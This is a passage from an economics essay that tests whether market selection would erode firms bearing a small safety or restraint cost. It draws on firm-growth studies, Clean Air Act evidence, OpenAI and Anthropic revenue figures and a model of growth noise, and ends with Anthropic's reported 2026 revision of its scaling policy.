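Almost all the explanatory power came from changes in productivity. Firms that had recently improved grew faster, but firms that had been highly productive for years did not. In the typical industry, the relationship was roughly

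effect on sales growth = 0.2 × (productivity this year − productivity last year)

with productivity measured in logarithms, so that small differences are percentages. Suppose a restraint cost permanently lowers a firm's productivity by 5%. In the first year its sales growth is about one percentage point lower. In the second year productivity is the same as the year before, so the effect is zero. By this estimate the firm ends up about 1% smaller than it would have been. In the growth model, a 5% cost would keep reducing its share for as long as its rival kept growing.

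Dosi and colleagues also measured how much of each industry's productivity growth came from more productive firms gaining workers at the expense of less productive ones. In the typical industry, this shift contributed 10% in France, 9% in the US, 6% in Britain and −1% in Germany. The rest came from improvements inside firms. Selection was no stronger in the US and Britain, although their markets are supposed to be more competitive.

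Higher profits seem to lead to little extra growth. In *Corporate performances and market selection*, Bottazzi, Dosi and colleagues (2010) studied Italian and French manufacturers with at least 20 employees over periods ending in 2004. More productive firms clearly earned higher profit margins, but neither productivity nor profit did much to predict growth. They estimated that productivity typically explained less than 5% of the variation in growth. That estimate may be too low, because it treats their index as a share of the variation their model explains, while their printed formula gives a share of all the variation. Under the printed formula, productivity accounts for about 12%, which is much closer to the later study's result.

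In *Testing the Principle of "Growth of the Fitter"*, Coad (2007) followed 9,721 French manufacturers from 1996 to 2002. Firms with higher past profits later grew faster in sales and employment but more slowly in value added.

We would expect little link between profit and growth if owners take profits out or managers don't want a larger company. An AI firm that reinvested everything would grow more like a bacterium. The weak results for French and Italian manufacturers therefore don't show that selection would stay weak in a Production Web.

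Newer evidence from Canada also suggests that the fittest firms don't always expand most. Using tax records, Yang, Cozzarin and Heinrich (2025), in *Productivity dispersion and firm growth in Canada*, found that growth in fixed assets, such as buildings and machines, rises with labour productivity up to a point and then falls, so the most productive firms added assets more slowly than firms in the middle. When the productivity gap between firms in an industry widened by 1%, the industry's growth rate fell by 0.06 percentage points. Under the replicator equation with constant growth rates, a wider fitness gap would instead make average growth accelerate.

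Part of the weakness may come from measurement. Value added depends on prices, so a wasteful firm that charges high prices can look efficient. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, chose industries where they could observe prices and quantities separately. They found that efficient producers tend to charge less, and that earlier studies had understated the effects of both efficiency and demand on survival by mixing the two together. A restrained firm with loyal customers could therefore survive despite its higher costs, and those costs might not appear in ordinary sales data.

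Another reason, Dosi and colleagues suggest, is that official industry categories are too broad. Fiat, Audi and Ferrari all make cars, but a buyer choosing a small Fiat isn't comparing it with a Ferrari. Within each part of the market, efficient firms might still gain on their direct competitors. When economists compare all carmakers at once, differences between the parts obscure those gains, though improvements by a single firm remain visible. Machine-run companies that sell standard steel or computing time to each other would have fewer such niches to shield them from competition.

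Dosi and colleagues' growth figures also cover only surviving firms. Around half of new firms close within five years, but the researchers couldn't distinguish closures from missing records in their data. If high-cost firms tend to fail outright, selection could be stronger than the growth figures suggest.

### Factories under the Clean Air Act

Pollution rules resemble a restraint cost more closely than general differences in productivity do. The US Clean Air Act imposes stricter rules on factories in counties where the air fails federal standards. A factory there has to pay for pollution controls that a similar factory in a cleaner county can avoid.

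Greenstone, List and Syverson (2012), in *The Effects of Environmental Regulation on the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing*, compared factories using nearly 1.2 million yearly observations from 1972 to 1993. Stricter environmental rules lowered the productivity of surviving polluting plants by about 2.6%. Correcting for price changes and plant closures raised the estimated loss to 4.8%. The economists estimated the cost at about $21 billion a year, or 8.8% of all manufacturing profits.

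The percentage is higher for profits because a firm pays its workers and suppliers before it can reinvest. If manufacturers reinvested all their profits, 8.8% would be a better estimate of c than 4.8%, although it spreads the cost over the whole sector and the regulated plants bore more than the average. At 8.8%, the odds halve every 11 doublings. But an industry that grows at 3% a year doubles only 0.9 times in 21 years, so the formula predicts a small loss over the period of the study:

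2^(−0.088 × 0.9) = 0.95

A regulated manufacturer would end up about 5% smaller relative to its unregulated rival.

Greenstone's earlier study (2002) found that between 1972 and 1987, the counties under stricter rules lost about 590,000 jobs and $37 billion of capital in polluting industries, relative to other counties. The national loss was smaller, because a factory that moved from a stricter county to another counts twice in this comparison, as a loss for the first and a gain for the second.

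Moving a factory changes shares much faster than reinvesting slightly more slowly does. The formula can't predict the effect of a move because it assumes that each firm's capital stays under the same rules. A company that can build its next plant in a county with looser rules doesn't have to outgrow its regulated competitors.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

The two best-known AI companies show how far shares can move for reasons unrelated to a small cost. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was more than $20 billion, according to its finance chief, as reported by Sherwood News in *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026). Anthropic's was about $9 billion.

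By midsummer 2026 Anthropic had overtaken it. The Business Times reported more than $40 billion for OpenAI in *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (2026). Reuters, in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026), gave Anthropic's figure for the end of July. Counting the doublings gives

OpenAI: log₂(40/20) = 1.00

Anthropic: log₂(65/9) = 2.85

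difference: 2.85 − 1.00 = 1.85 doublings

OpenAI lost 1.85 doublings of ground to Anthropic in about seven months. A firm whose restraint slows its growth by 1% would lose that much ground only after its rival had doubled 185 times (1.85/0.01).

If restraint alone had caused OpenAI's slower growth, its restraint cost would have to be 1.85/2.85, or 65%, which is implausibly high. The shift doesn't show that Anthropic benefited from its reputation for caution either, since the companies differ in their products, customers and supply of chips. Revenue is also a poor measure of capital, because a company can sell far more without owning more machines, and it can spend heavily on machines before they bring in any revenue.

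OpenAI may since have retaken the lead. In late September, Axios reported in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026) that the company's annual recurring revenue had almost reached $70 billion. If Anthropic's revenue had not grown since July, OpenAI would have regained about 0.8 of a doubling, equivalent to a 1% cost over about 80 doublings, but Anthropic's revenue probably did grow. The midsummer and September figures all rest on unnamed sources, and a rise from $40 billion to $70 billion in about seven weeks suggests that the reports may measure revenue differently.

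### How long chance can hide a cost

To see how long such random variation can hide a restraint cost, suppose the restrained firm's growth rate averages gc less than its rival's, and each firm's growth also varies randomly from year to year with standard deviation σ. The variation is independent between firms and between years.

As Schweitzer shows for random proportional growth, the variance of the logarithm of a firm's size increases in proportion to time. After t years it is σ²t for each firm. The logarithm of the odds is the difference between the two firms' logarithms, so the variances add up to 2σ²t and

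expected loss = gct

standard deviation = σ√(2t)

The loss equals one standard deviation when gct = σ√(2t). Square both sides and solve for t:

t = 2σ²/(gc)²

If the firms started equal, the restrained firm has about an 84% chance of being behind at that point. A 98% chance would require two standard deviations, which takes four times as long.

Now take N restrained firms and N unrestrained ones and compare the average logarithm of size in each group. Averaging divides the variance by N, so the time becomes

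t = 2σ²/(N(gc)²)

With 100 firms in each group, the cost becomes visible 100 times sooner.

In Dosi and colleagues' data, the standard deviation of yearly growth within an industry ranged from about 20% in France to 40% in Britain. The following table uses those figures to show how many years it takes for the expected loss to equal one standard deviation in an economy that doubles every year (g = 0.693).

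| Restraint cost | One firm of each type, σ = 20% | One of each, σ = 40% | 100 of each, σ = 20% | 100 of each, σ = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,665 | 6,660 | 17 | 67 |
| 5% | 67 | 266 | 0.7 | 2.7 |
| 10% | 17 | 67 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

Between two firms, the effect of even a 10% restraint cost would not be clearly distinguishable from random variation in growth within the roughly 13 doublings that Earth's sunlight allows. After 13 annual doublings, a firm with a 5% restraint cost would still have about a one in three chance of being larger than its rival (an expected loss of 0.45 against a standard deviation of 1.02). The loss would be much more predictable across an economy of many firms.

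This makes the results for today's firms less surprising. At 3% growth, a 5% cost lowers a firm's growth by only 0.15 percentage points a year. With σ at 20%, that difference would take about 36,000 years to show up between a single pair of firms. If half of the 36,144 manufacturers had such a cost and every firm reported for seven years, the expected loss would be 1.05%, with a standard deviation of 0.56%. At the British level of variation, the standard deviation would be 1.1%, and the loss could easily be missed. Dosi and colleagues' results are therefore good evidence against a strong effect from the large productivity gaps they measured, but they can't rule out a tiny permanent effect from a small restraint cost.

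A real firm's growth is slightly correlated from one year to the next. Bottazzi and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.19 in Italy and 0.17 in France. A lucky year therefore makes another slightly more likely, which increases the long-run variance and lengthens the times in the table by 40% to 50%.

Larger firms might grow more steadily. Schweitzer describes a rule under which the variance of growth is inversely proportional to size to the power of about 0.2, so a firm a thousand times larger has a quarter of the variance, and its restraint cost would become visible in a quarter of the time. But Fontanelli, Napoletano and Secchi, in *Rethinking volatility scaling in firm growth*, find that among French manufacturers, volatility falls steeply with size only for small firms and then levels off. If AI companies followed the French pattern, the largest would be hardly steadier than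 other large ones. They may also be much less steady than manufacturers, as the changes in OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue suggest. If σ were 100% rather than 20%, the restraint cost would take 25 times as long to become visible.

Pooling firms also can't remove luck that a whole group shares. If all the restrained firms run on solar power, a bad year for solar panels affects every one of them. If such shared shocks give the yearly difference in growth between the two groups a standard deviation of 5%, the effect of a 1% cost takes at least 52 years to match one standard deviation of the accumulated luck (0.05²/0.00693²), however many firms there are. A 5% cost takes about two years.

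### Firms that change policy first

All these tests treat restraint as fixed, but a firm can drop it long before it loses any share. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it sets itself for handling dangerous AI capabilities. It had previously pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

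Anthropic's reported annualised revenue grew about sevenfold between the end of 2025 and July, so selection through slower growth can't explain its decision. The new condition resembles the strategy of the players in Han and colleagues' race who stay safe only while others do. The condition may also make Anthropic more willing to join a common slowdown than to stop alone, and in September the company was among those that endorsed a slower pace for the whole industry. One company's decision is weak evidence about other companies, and the pledge concerned dangerous AI, not clean water or farmland.

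Still, such decisions can matter more than slower growth even if they are uncommon. With a 5% cost and annual doubling, slower growth reduces the share of restrained firms that hold half the economy by 0.87 percentage points a year. If firms with one-fiftieth of the restrained output abandoned restraint each year, that would reduce the share by 1 percentage point.

Such changes would also be hard to find in studies of firm growth. A firm that abandons restraint at the first sign of competitive pressure never falls behind, so the data would show little difference in growth between restrained and unrestrained firms. Economists could then measure weak selection between firms in an industry where competition had eliminated almost all restraint.
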